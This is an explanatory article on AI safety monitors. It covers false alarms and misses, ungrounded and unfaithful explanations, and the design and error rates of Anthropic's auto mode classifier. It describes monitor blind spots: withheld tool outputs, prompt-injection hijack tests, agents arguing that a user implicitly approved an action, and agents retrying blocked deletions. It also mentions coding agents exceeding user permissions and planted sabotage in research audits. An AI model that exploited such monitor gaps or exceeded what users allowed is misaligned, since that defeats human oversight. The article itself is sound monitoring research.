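# Why an AI monitor's mistaken verdicts and its mistaken explanations need different safeguards

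## What a monitor reports and the ways each part can be wrong

An AI monitor is a system that reads what a person or another AI system does and flags or blocks what it judges harmful or forbidden. AI companies run monitors on chatbot conversations, for instance to catch people who want help with a cyberattack. They also run them on coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out commands for a user and sometimes destroy things the user wanted to keep. The monitor's verdict is its decision to flag or pass a case, or to block or allow it. Many monitors also give a confidence score, meant as the probability that the verdict is right or that the case is harmful. Some give an explanation, a text that states the reason for the verdict. A human reviewer may then read the flag and decide what happens next.

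A monitor's verdict can be wrong in two ways. It can flag acceptable behavior, which is a false alarm, or pass harmful behavior, which is a miss. How much either error matters depends partly on the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are harmful. When the base rate is very low, even a monitor that rarely errs can have poor precision, meaning that only a small share of its flags are correct.

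A monitor can correctly block a command but give a false reason, or describe a command accurately but block it by mistake. Fixing one of these faults usually leaves the other in place. For example, raising the threshold for a flag will reduce false alarms, but the reasons given for the remaining flags may be just as false as before.

### How monitors produce scores and reasons

The cheapest monitors produce only a number. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text, instead of the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one for Google's language models. Developers train a logistic regression or a small neural network on activations from sample conversations. The system then uses the probe to score new conversations and intervenes when a score exceeds a threshold. The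 probe outperformed language models at the same job for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the cases with middling scores, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide.

A probe can also run while the model is still writing. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the score can stay low through a refusal and rise if the model starts to help. Neither probe gives a reviewer any reasons. A probe's score also isn't automatically a probability. Someone has to check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts scored 80% are right 80% of the time.

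A monitor built on a language model can explain its verdicts in writing. Most guardrails, the monitors that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, give only a safety label, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). Others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, or give the verdict first and then justify it. In the monitor for Anthropic's coding agent, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model first answers yes or no in a single token, then reasons in writing about only the commands it flagged. If the monitor blocks a command, it sends the command back to the agent with the reason.

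A monitor's verdict may not follow from its reasons, even when it writes the reasons first. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards built on the same base model and found that training the model to give its verdict directly worked as well as training it to reason first. In the reasoning guards, the model had in effect determined its verdict before the reasoning began, and the text only restated it. The benchmarks may have been too easy for reasoning to help, so reasoning could still help on harder cases.

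In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe a guard that reaches its verdict without writing anything, which makes it much faster. A reader can request a written explanation afterwards. They trained the guard to reproduce the reasoning of a "teacher" model, and its explanations came out close in meaning to the teacher's. This similarity is good evidence that the explanations read like competent analysis, but weaker evidence that they give the guard's own reasons, although the guard derives both the verdict and the explanation from the same internal representation.

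### A running example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete her merged branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a shared code repository. Once someone merges it, its changes are in the main copy, so deleting the branch loses nothing. The agent writes a command to delete her merged branches from the shared server, but the search pattern also matches a colleague's unmerged branch. Running the command could destroy the colleague's work. The command also contains the word "force", which doesn't affect what it deletes. The monitor correctly blocks the command.

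The case resembles one that Anthropic adapts from its incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

In version A, the monitor's verdict is right, but its reason is invented. It writes that the agent tried to delete the production database, when no database appears in the record.

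In version B, the monitor writes that the command would delete the colleague's unmerged branch, which is true. But the word "force" triggered the block. The monitor would have allowed the same deletion if the command hadn't included that word.

Version C changes the command so that its pattern matches only the user's own merged branches. The monitor still blocks it, writing that the deletion would destroy a teammate's work that exists nowhere else. The verdict is a false alarm, and the explanation describes a risk that is plausible in general but absent here.

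### Right, grounded and faithful

Whether the verdict is right depends on what the command would have done and what the user had allowed, not on how the explanation is worded.

An explanation is grounded when the record supports its claims about the case. Here the record is the user's request, the command and the state of the repository, and a reviewer who has all three can refute version A in a minute. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adds a requirement specific to monitors, that the explanation should also apply the safety policy correctly.

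An explanation is faithful when it states what caused the monitor's verdict. Reading the record won't reveal that version B's explanation is unfaithful, because everything the explanation states is true. To find the fault, someone has to change the command and run the monitor again. The fault matters because this monitor will pass the next agent that deletes a colleague's branch using a command without the word "force", and anyone who has read the explanation will expect the monitor to block that agent.

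A monitor can also give a largely accurate description and still reach the wrong verdict. When Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its monitor had let through, it found that in most cases the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but had interpreted a remark by the user as permitting more than it did.

Research on citations has an especially clean version of the difference between grounded and faithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a language model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. Perhaps the model took the answer from the document. Perhaps it had the answer already from its training and attached a document that fitted. The output is identical either way. (Some papers in that field use "answer faithfulness" for support by the cited document,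 which is a matter of grounding.)

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a small change to the source passages shifts such citations. They had a small language model answer questions from five passages, with a citation on every sentence. Then they copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The method detects only citations that four copied words can shift, so the true share of unfaithful citations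 may be higher.

An explanation with any of these faults may still convince a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot the mistake in it. All three versions of the branch example would probably convince a busy reviewer who does not open the record.

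Accurate verdicts don't show that a monitor's explanations are correct. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) discusses language models that explain human choices and describes a successful predictor paired with a persuasive narrator. The predictor gets the answers right and the narrator supplies plausible reasons, but those reasons aren't connected to how the predictor reached its answers. A probe that passed its flags to a language model to write up would be such a system.

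Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the model based its prediction on that reason. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

### Confabulation in people

Confabulation means giving a plausible reason that is ungrounded or unfaithful, without intending to deceive. People do it too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

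Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider who only hears the situation described should explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file in which five details had been varied, including whether the applicant had spilled a cup of coffee. The women judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people guessed the effects from brief descriptions, without seeing the file. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were almost perfectly accurate about judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count. For judgments of how likable, sympathetic or flexible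 the applicant seemed, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the details' actual effects.

Each of those correlations is based on only five details, and critics who reanalyzed the data found signs that the readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the people in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed confabulation in individuals, not only in group averages. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Their explanations of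 choices they had not made were as confident and detailed as those of their real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face they had been handed was solemn, so the real preference had left some trace.

### What carries over to language models

Choice blindness carries over to language models only in part. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models pick the better of two chatbot replies, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Human annotators in a similar test missed 91% of swaps. But the models could reread their earlier answers and reasons. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and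 one went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

A language model's account of its earlier decision can depend heavily on the text it is given. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that once a model's randomly sampled choice was in its record, its explanations matched that choice. This match does not show that the stated reason caused the choice. A monitor that explains a block after the fact may likewise only be giving a reason that fits the recorded decision.

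Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders applies better to AI models, though results so far are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

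In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result when they asked models to explain particular decisions. Observers who read a model's own explanation predicted its answers to similar cases better than observers who read no explanation or one from another model. Still, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. A monitor also explains particular decisions, so this second study is the closer match to monitoring, although its tasks were different, such as diagnosing heart disease from a patient profile.

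An operator can test a monitor on the same command with one word changed, as often as needed. Researchers could not repeat the stocking experiment this way because each shopper would remember the first trial. Such tests are still only proxies for the monitor's decision process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

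In the branch example, each kind of error falls on different people and shows up in different evidence:

| Error | Who bears the harm | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm (version C) | The user whose harmless work stops; reviewers who lose time on it | What the command would have deleted, and what the user had allowed |
| Miss | The colleague whose work disappears | Damage reports, or an independent check of commands the monitor passed |
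| Miscalibrated confidence score | Reviewers who use the number to decide what to check | Scores set against how often the verdicts proved right, over many cases |
| Ungrounded explanation (version A) | The user and her agent, who get no usable hint about what to fix; the reviewer who looks for a database problem | The request, the command and the state of the repository |
| Unfaithful explanation (version B) | Operators who expect the monitor to catch the next such deletion, and whoever loses work when it doesn't | Reruns with one detail changed, such as the word "force" removed |

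## How often a correct verdict comes with a wrong explanation

Several studies have measured how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong explanation, as in version A of the branch example. Most of them concern code review. Code suits these studies because developers who have fixed a flaw usually know its cause, so a grader can compare that cause with the one the model names. This comparison tests whether an explanation is grounded but not whether it is faithful, so an explanation that passes may still have the fault in version B.

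### Explanations of real software flaws

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 114 security flaws from real software. Each model saw the flawed code and the patched version separately, and had to say whether the code was vulnerable and name the root cause. Human experts had already verified the root cause of every flaw. The researchers used two prompts, one of which told the model what type of weakness to look for, and collected 4,560 answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with the verified one. It rejected explanations that named a different cause, pointed to the wrong function or variable, left out an essential causal link or were too generic.

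The explanation was wrong in 725 (30.3%) of the 2,394 cases where the verdict was right. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness.

Their leading example is a report by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a C function. The function copied text with the command strncpy, in a call that could read memory past the end of the text. The model correctly flagged the function, but it blamed a different command, sprintf, and described the use of strncpy as "good practice". A developer who followed the report would probably rewrite the sprintf call and leave the flaw in place.

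To check the AI judge, GPT-5, two of the researchers coded by hand 200 explanations it had accepted and 200 it had rejected. They found errors in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances. If those rates hold among the correct verdicts, the true share of wrong explanations is about 29%, so correcting for the judge's errors hardly changes the result.

A bigger reservation is that the verdicts were poor. Half of the code samples were flawed, and the models were right only 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. A model that guesses will often be right by accident, and there is no particular reason to expect it to name the right cause when it is.

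The 30.3% also covers correct verdicts that patched code was safe, but a reviewer mostly sees flags. Some models did far worse on flags alone. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the flawed samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10% of all flawed samples, so more than seven in eight of its correct flags had a wrong explanation.

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer tools seem to do better. Lu and colleagues used a combined score that counts a flag on flawed code as correct only if the stated cause is right. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, among the strongest of the ten, scored between about 29% and 50%. In a separate exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look up related code, scored 78% and 81%.

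When the explanations were wrong, the models had mostly misread the code or reasoned badly from it, and had less often invented things that weren't there. Misreadings and bad reasoning are probably harder to spot than version A's imaginary database, because the explanation refers to lines that exist.

### Why a better detector can have worse explanations

More recent models also give many wrong explanations when the evidence is spread across a large project. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three models on 100 flaws in Python projects, along with the fixed versions. In the DREA detector, a strong model plans the investigation and a cheaper one searches the project's files. For comparison, the same strong models judged each function without seeing the rest of the project. GPT-4.1 graded the explanation for every correct flag against the public description of the flaw and the code that fixed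 it.

Between 26% and 55% of the correct flags had a flawed explanation, depending on the model and the method. (The same pattern gives *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) its title.)

| Model and method | Flaws flagged, out of 100 | Flagged and correctly explained | Share of correct flags correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function only | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA | 80 | 36 | 45% |
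| GLM-4.7, function only | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| GLM-4.7 with DREA | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, function only | 42 | 31 | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with DREA | 53 | 36 | 68% |

With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught twice as many flaws, but the share of those flaws it explained correctly fell from 59% to 45%. Sun and Meng attribute the drop to the flaws caught only with DREA, which tend to be harder and therefore harder to explain. DREA added 41 correct flags but only 13 correct explanations, about a third as many, which lowers the overall share even if the model explains the easier flaws as well as before.

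Part of the drop may have occurred because DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged functions more readily with DREA. It raised false alarms on 45 of the 100 patched functions instead of 32. A model that flags more readily will also flag some extra flawed functions without identifying the flaw.

An operator should read the share together with the counts. One who looked only at the share, in the last column, would reject DREA for two of the three models, even though it produced a larger number of correctly explained flags with all three.

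The judge counted an explanation as wrong if it described a plausible flaw other than the documented one, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Two security researchers who labeled 50 of the cases agreed with the judge on 96% and 94% of them. But they worked from the same evidence about the documented flaw, so their agreement doesn't show whether some rejected explanations described other real problems.

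When the models gave a wrong explanation, it was often "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw was. They were especially bad at detecting missing protections, such as an absent permission check.

### Where correct verdicts usually have correct explanations

Wrong explanations are much rarer in some settings. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review 114 pairs of small chip-design modules, with one correct and one buggy module in each pair. The models correctly flagged buggy modules 1,309 times and named the real defect in 94% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 (without extended thinking) named it every time they correctly flagged a buggy module.

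The weaker models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but gave a correct explanation for only 41% of all buggy modules, so more than two in five of its correct flags had a bad explanation. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the bugs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules. As Mahmud points out, a reviewer that rejects most code will catch most bugs, often for the wrong reason. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset was wrong, but both cited a legal construct as the defect and didn't mention the reset.

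These modules were at most 134 lines long, and each came with a specification of what it should do, so the reviewer had nearly all the information it needed. This probably explains much of why the results are so much better than those for whole Python projects.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, offer more direct evidence that missing information matters. They asked models to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the citation. It flagged all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main test, it also received the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. It flagged 43 of 48 outdated citations and gave the right reason for all 43.

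A monitor that sees a command but not the state of the repository is in a similar position to the pilot. It may learn that deletions from a shared server are often harmful and block the right ones, but it has to guess what each would destroy.

### How far to trust an AI grader

All of these figures depend on an AI judge, except those of Shah and colleagues, who had models choose a reason from a fixed list. Mahmud used two judges, with a third to settle disagreements. The two agreed on 93% of explanations, but almost all the explanations were right, so two judges who approved nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.54. Both judges also favored explanations by models from their own company, by up to 9 percentage points. A person then checked the 50 explanations labeled as false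 claims and confirmed 48.

Other checks have had worse results. *Solver to System* (2026) covers 488 correct verdicts that a piece of scientific simulation code was invalid. An expert and an AI judge separately assessed a sample of 20 explanations. Ten of these were by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the AI judge found incorrect claims in six of them, while the expert found incorrect claims in four.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a jury of AI models graded analyses of security flaws with access to the reference answer. On 59 test cases, its accuracy did not significantly exceed the baseline. The jury approved one analysis that both an audit and an independent expert had rejected.

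An operator who uses an AI judge should have people check a sample of its labels, including those for explanations it approved. The judge should come from a different developer than the monitor.

### Verdicts and causes in audits of research

People also find it hard to get both the verdict and the explanation right. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out AI safety projects, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws that distorted the conclusion. Twenty-five human auditors did 104 audits of the records of 22 such projects. In each audit, they gave a probability that the record was sabotaged and up to five guesses about how.

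The researchers scored the probabilities using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record gives a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect auditor would score 1, and random numbers would score about 0.5.

The human auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. Because a record could contain several planted flaws, they had 155 opportunities to identify one, and they fully identified the flaw in 27 of them (17%).

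Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws. It probably did better than the people at identifying flaws, but the 95% intervals for both differences include zero. The people had some advantages that Fable 5.1 lacked, including reports from an older AI model and permission to run experiments.

An AUROC of 0.59 and an identification rate of 17% are on different scales, so the gap between them means little. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas a random guess at what is wrong with a research project will almost always fail. The 17% is also a share of all the planted flaws, while the 30.3% that Lu and colleagues found is a share of correct verdicts only.

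Still, the audits show that auditors can do well at either skill while doing badly at the other. One auditor fully identified a planted flaw but put the probability of sabotage below 50%. For the sabotage that the researcher expected to be hardest to detect, no auditor, human or AI, identified any of the flaws even partially, yet the human auditors' AUROC was 0.75, higher than their overall score. There were only two distinct cases of this kind, so the 0.75 is very uncertain.

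Even the 17% may overstate how often the auditor's explanation would be useful in practice. Shenoy and colleagues counted a correct guess no matter how little confidence the auditor had in it, and auditors often listed wrong guesses alongside the right one. A team that received such a report might not know which problem to fix.

### What this means for 100 flags

Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false alarms, so its precision is 80%. Suppose also that 24 of the 80 correct flags have a wrong explanation, matching the 30% rate Lu and colleagues found. Someone who acts on the explanations as written, for example by fixing the fault each one describes, will do the right thing in only 56 cases.

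The number of usable flags depends heavily on the monitor. About 75 flags would be usable as written if 6% of the explanations were wrong, as in the chip-design study, but only 36 would be if 55% were wrong, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 in DREA.

A precision of 80% is optimistic for some uses. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-based and traditional code scanners on open-source projects in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, and 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings they sampled were false alarms. At that precision, about 8.5%, and with 30% of explanations wrong, only about 6 flags in 100 would be correct and have a correct explanation.

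Appeals against verdicts would not uncover the 24 wrong explanations. Suppose that everyone affected by a false alarm appeals and wins. This removes the 20 false alarms and raises precision to 100%, but 24 of the remaining 80 explanations, or 30%, are still wrong. The people deciding appeals have no reason to open those cases, because they review only whether the flag was right. To find the wrong explanations, someone has to check the explanations for a sample of correct flags.

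### Does the reason matter if the block was right?

In some settings, a correct block works just as well with a wrong explanation. If a monitor automatically stops the deletion of a colleague's branch and nobody uses its explanation, the branch is just as safe when the explanation is false. If the user can also easily undo a mistaken block, a false explanation does little harm. The operator of such a monitor should probably focus on reducing false alarms and misses, and could leave out explanations altogether.

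Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent sends the reason for its verdict back to the agent, which may then change its plan. If the monitor correctly blocks a deletion but gives the wrong reason, that the agent tried to delete the production database, the agent could confirm that its command touches no database and try the same deletion again.

The reply fails most clearly when a developer uses the explanation to make a repair. The developer who rewrites the sprintf call has spent time on the wrong line and may now believe the function is safe. A flag with no explanation could have been better, because the developer would at least have looked for the cause.

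A sanction is also a judgment about what someone did. Suppose the operator suspends the user in the branch example for trying to delete a database. What she did attempt might justify the suspension, but the operator has accused her of something else. She can show that the accusation is false, and she can't learn from it what to avoid.

A wrong explanation can also make many later verdicts worse, even when the original verdict was correct. An operator who reads about the database may write a rule to protect databases, or use the explanation as an example when training the next monitor, but neither would protect the colleague's branch.

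A wrong explanation may also be a sign that the monitor's next verdict is unreliable. If the monitor flagged the function because it misread the sprintf call, it was right by luck, and it may miss the same strncpy flaw in a function without sprintf. Sun and Meng call correct verdicts with wrong explanations "lucky hits". The name fits only if the explanation gives the real cause of the verdict, which they didn't test. A monitor could also respond to the real flaw and then describe it badly, in which case its next verdict might be fine.

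### One joint score or two separate ones

An evaluator can combine a monitor's verdict and explanation into one joint score, which counts a harmful case as caught only if both are right. This is mainly useful because a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Llama 3.1 8B looks like a sensitive detector when all its flags count, but a very poor one when only correctly explained flags do.

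A joint score hides where the trouble lies, however. With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both caught and correctly explained 36 of the 100 flaws. The joint score is the share of flaws caught multiplied by the share of those catches that are correctly explained:

- DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36
- GPT-5.2: 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36

DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 20 flaws and wrongly explained 44, so its users mainly need a check on its explanations. GPT-5.2 missed 47 and wrongly explained 17, so its users mainly need another way to catch the flaws it misses. To get 36 well-explained flags, a team would have to read 125 from DeepSeek-V3.2 or 81 from GPT-5.2, counting false alarms on the patched code. Sun and Meng therefore suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 for audits where a miss would be serious, and GPT-5.2 where analysts have little time and every report must be usable.

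Readers can calculate the joint score from the two separate scores, but they can't recover the separate scores from the joint one. This is a good reason to report the two separately, with the counts. The joint score is still useful for testing whether a monitor is good enough for a job in which people will act on its explanations.

Joint scores also depend on what the grader accepts. Under the strict grading instructions in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an explanation fails if it states only that one answer is better than another, or if it names an error other than the main one.

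Lu and colleagues scored answers strictly for flawed code but leniently for patched code. If a model flagged patched code, they still counted the answer as correct when its reasoning matched the verified account of the flaw and its fix. This may be a fair way to measure whether a model understands code. But scoring a monitor this way would hide false alarms, which stop a user's harmless work even when the monitor understands it well.

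A monitor's stated reasons can still help sort false alarms. When Shah and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 answers that cited the current standard, it objected to 19 of 48. None of the objections was that the standard was out of date, which was the error under test. The false-alarm rate is therefore 40% if every objection counts, and zero if only objections about outdated standards count. The zero rate describes how well the model checks dates, but the monitor would hold up users' answers at the 40% rate.

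## Measuring false alarms and misses

An operator has to write down what the monitor should flag before measuring how often it errs, because the false-alarm rate can depend on which objections count as mistaken. In the branch example, the operator would have to specify whether "delete my merged branches" covers branches on a shared server, and whether deleting a colleague's work by mistake counts as harmful.

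The next step is to collect cases and label each one as harmful or acceptable under the policy. Two people should label the same cases separately, because their disagreements show where the policy is unclear. The disputed cases should stay in the test, since dropping them would make it easier than the monitor's real work.

The operator can then measure two rates, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define as follows:

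- Miss rate = harmful cases passed ÷ all harmful cases
- False-alarm rate = acceptable cases flagged ÷ all acceptable cases

The false alarm rate is measured only on harmless cases and the miss rate only on harmful ones, so the operator can use a separate collection for each. Ordinary traffic is best for measuring false alarms because it contains the harmless work that users really do. Harmful cases are rare in it, so they have to come from past incidents or staged attacks. Neither source includes the harmful cases that nobody noticed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag.

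### How auto mode checks a command

Anthropic has published the design and error rates of the monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor is part of auto mode, a setting that lets Claude Code run commands without prompting the user to approve each one.

Many actions never reach the monitor's language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those through version control. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

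The classifier's prompt contains the policy, which by default has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logging and pushing code straight to a project's main branch. It also lists exceptions and the systems to trust. Users can change all of these. A fixed part of the prompt treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion.

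In the first stage, the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer and is told to err on the side of blocking. In the second, it gets the same input again, but only for the flagged actions, and is told to reason carefully. The second stage can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage passed, so adding it can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the text of each command. Anthropic withholds everything the agent writes about its actions, because the agent might argue for a bad one, for instance by claiming that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

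Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs too. On a set of real harmful actions, it missed more when it also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs. It missed the fewest when it received only the agent's actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding the outputs removes evidence the classifier could use. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. In the branch example, the classifier would not receive the server's list of branches, so it could not tell that the pattern matches a colleague's branch.

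### Auto mode's error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three collections: 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real harmful actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
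|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the harmful actions the first stage had flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about 9 misses, and such a small number leaves a lot to chance. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

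(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the monitor might miss anywhere from one harmful action in eleven to nearly one in three. Anthropic would need about 600 harmful cases to measure a miss rate of about 17% to within 3 percentage points. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it is based on 10,000 actions.

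The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the 52 cases were chosen and used. People had noticed every one of these actions, so the set leaves out harmful actions too subtle to notice, and the monitor may also be more likely to miss those. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% is probably somewhat optimistic.

The measured false-alarm rate could be slightly too high, because some of the 40 or so blocked actions may have been harmful. If 1 in 1,000 of the employees' actions was harmful, the 10,000 would include about 10 harmful ones, and the monitor would have correctly blocked about 8 of them. An operator can check by having someone read every flag from the ordinary traffic, which takes little time with so few.

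### Newer figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from several later tests, but no new false-alarm rate. In one test, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic had prepared for an experiment on human approval. The miss rate was 11%, compared with 17% on the 52 earlier cases, but those cases were probably harder. Their danger often depended on what the user had permitted, whereas the commands in this test were clearly dangerous.

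The AI safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including whether a repository is public and what state it is in. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks. Among those, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic studied.

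Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Without a matching false-alarm rate, it's also unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment, because a monitor can miss less just by blocking more.

A third result is almost no evidence of how well the monitor works. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models running in auto mode by planting instructions in the material they read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average with no monitor. To test a monitor, an evaluator has to give it harmful actions directly or use an agent that takes them often enough.

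### What a low base rate does to precision

Anthropic's March figures remain its only published pair of rates for the same version of auto mode, so they are the best basis for estimating precision. Suppose the classifier checks one million actions and 1 in 1,000 is harmful:

- Of the 1,000 harmful actions, it blocks 83%, or 830, and misses 170.
- Of the 999,000 acceptable actions, it blocks 0.4%, or about 4,000.
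- Precision is 830 ÷ (830 + 3,996), or about 17%.

Five out of six blocks would therefore be mistakes, even though the monitor is right about more than 99% of actions. The base rate largely determines the result:

| Base rate | Harmful actions blocked | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

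Uncertainty about the miss rate affects precision much less. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 19% if the miss rate were 9% and 15% if it were 30%. But the number of harmful actions missed would more than triple, from 90 to 300 out of every 1,000.

Using the first stage alone would catch about 104 more harmful actions but raise about 85,000 false alarms, for a precision of 1%. The second stage prevents nearly 800 false alarms for each harmful action it wrongly clears. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of each kind of error. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. A precision of 17% is probably tolerable when these are the consequences of a false alarm, but it would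 be indefensible if each flag led to the suspension of a user's account.

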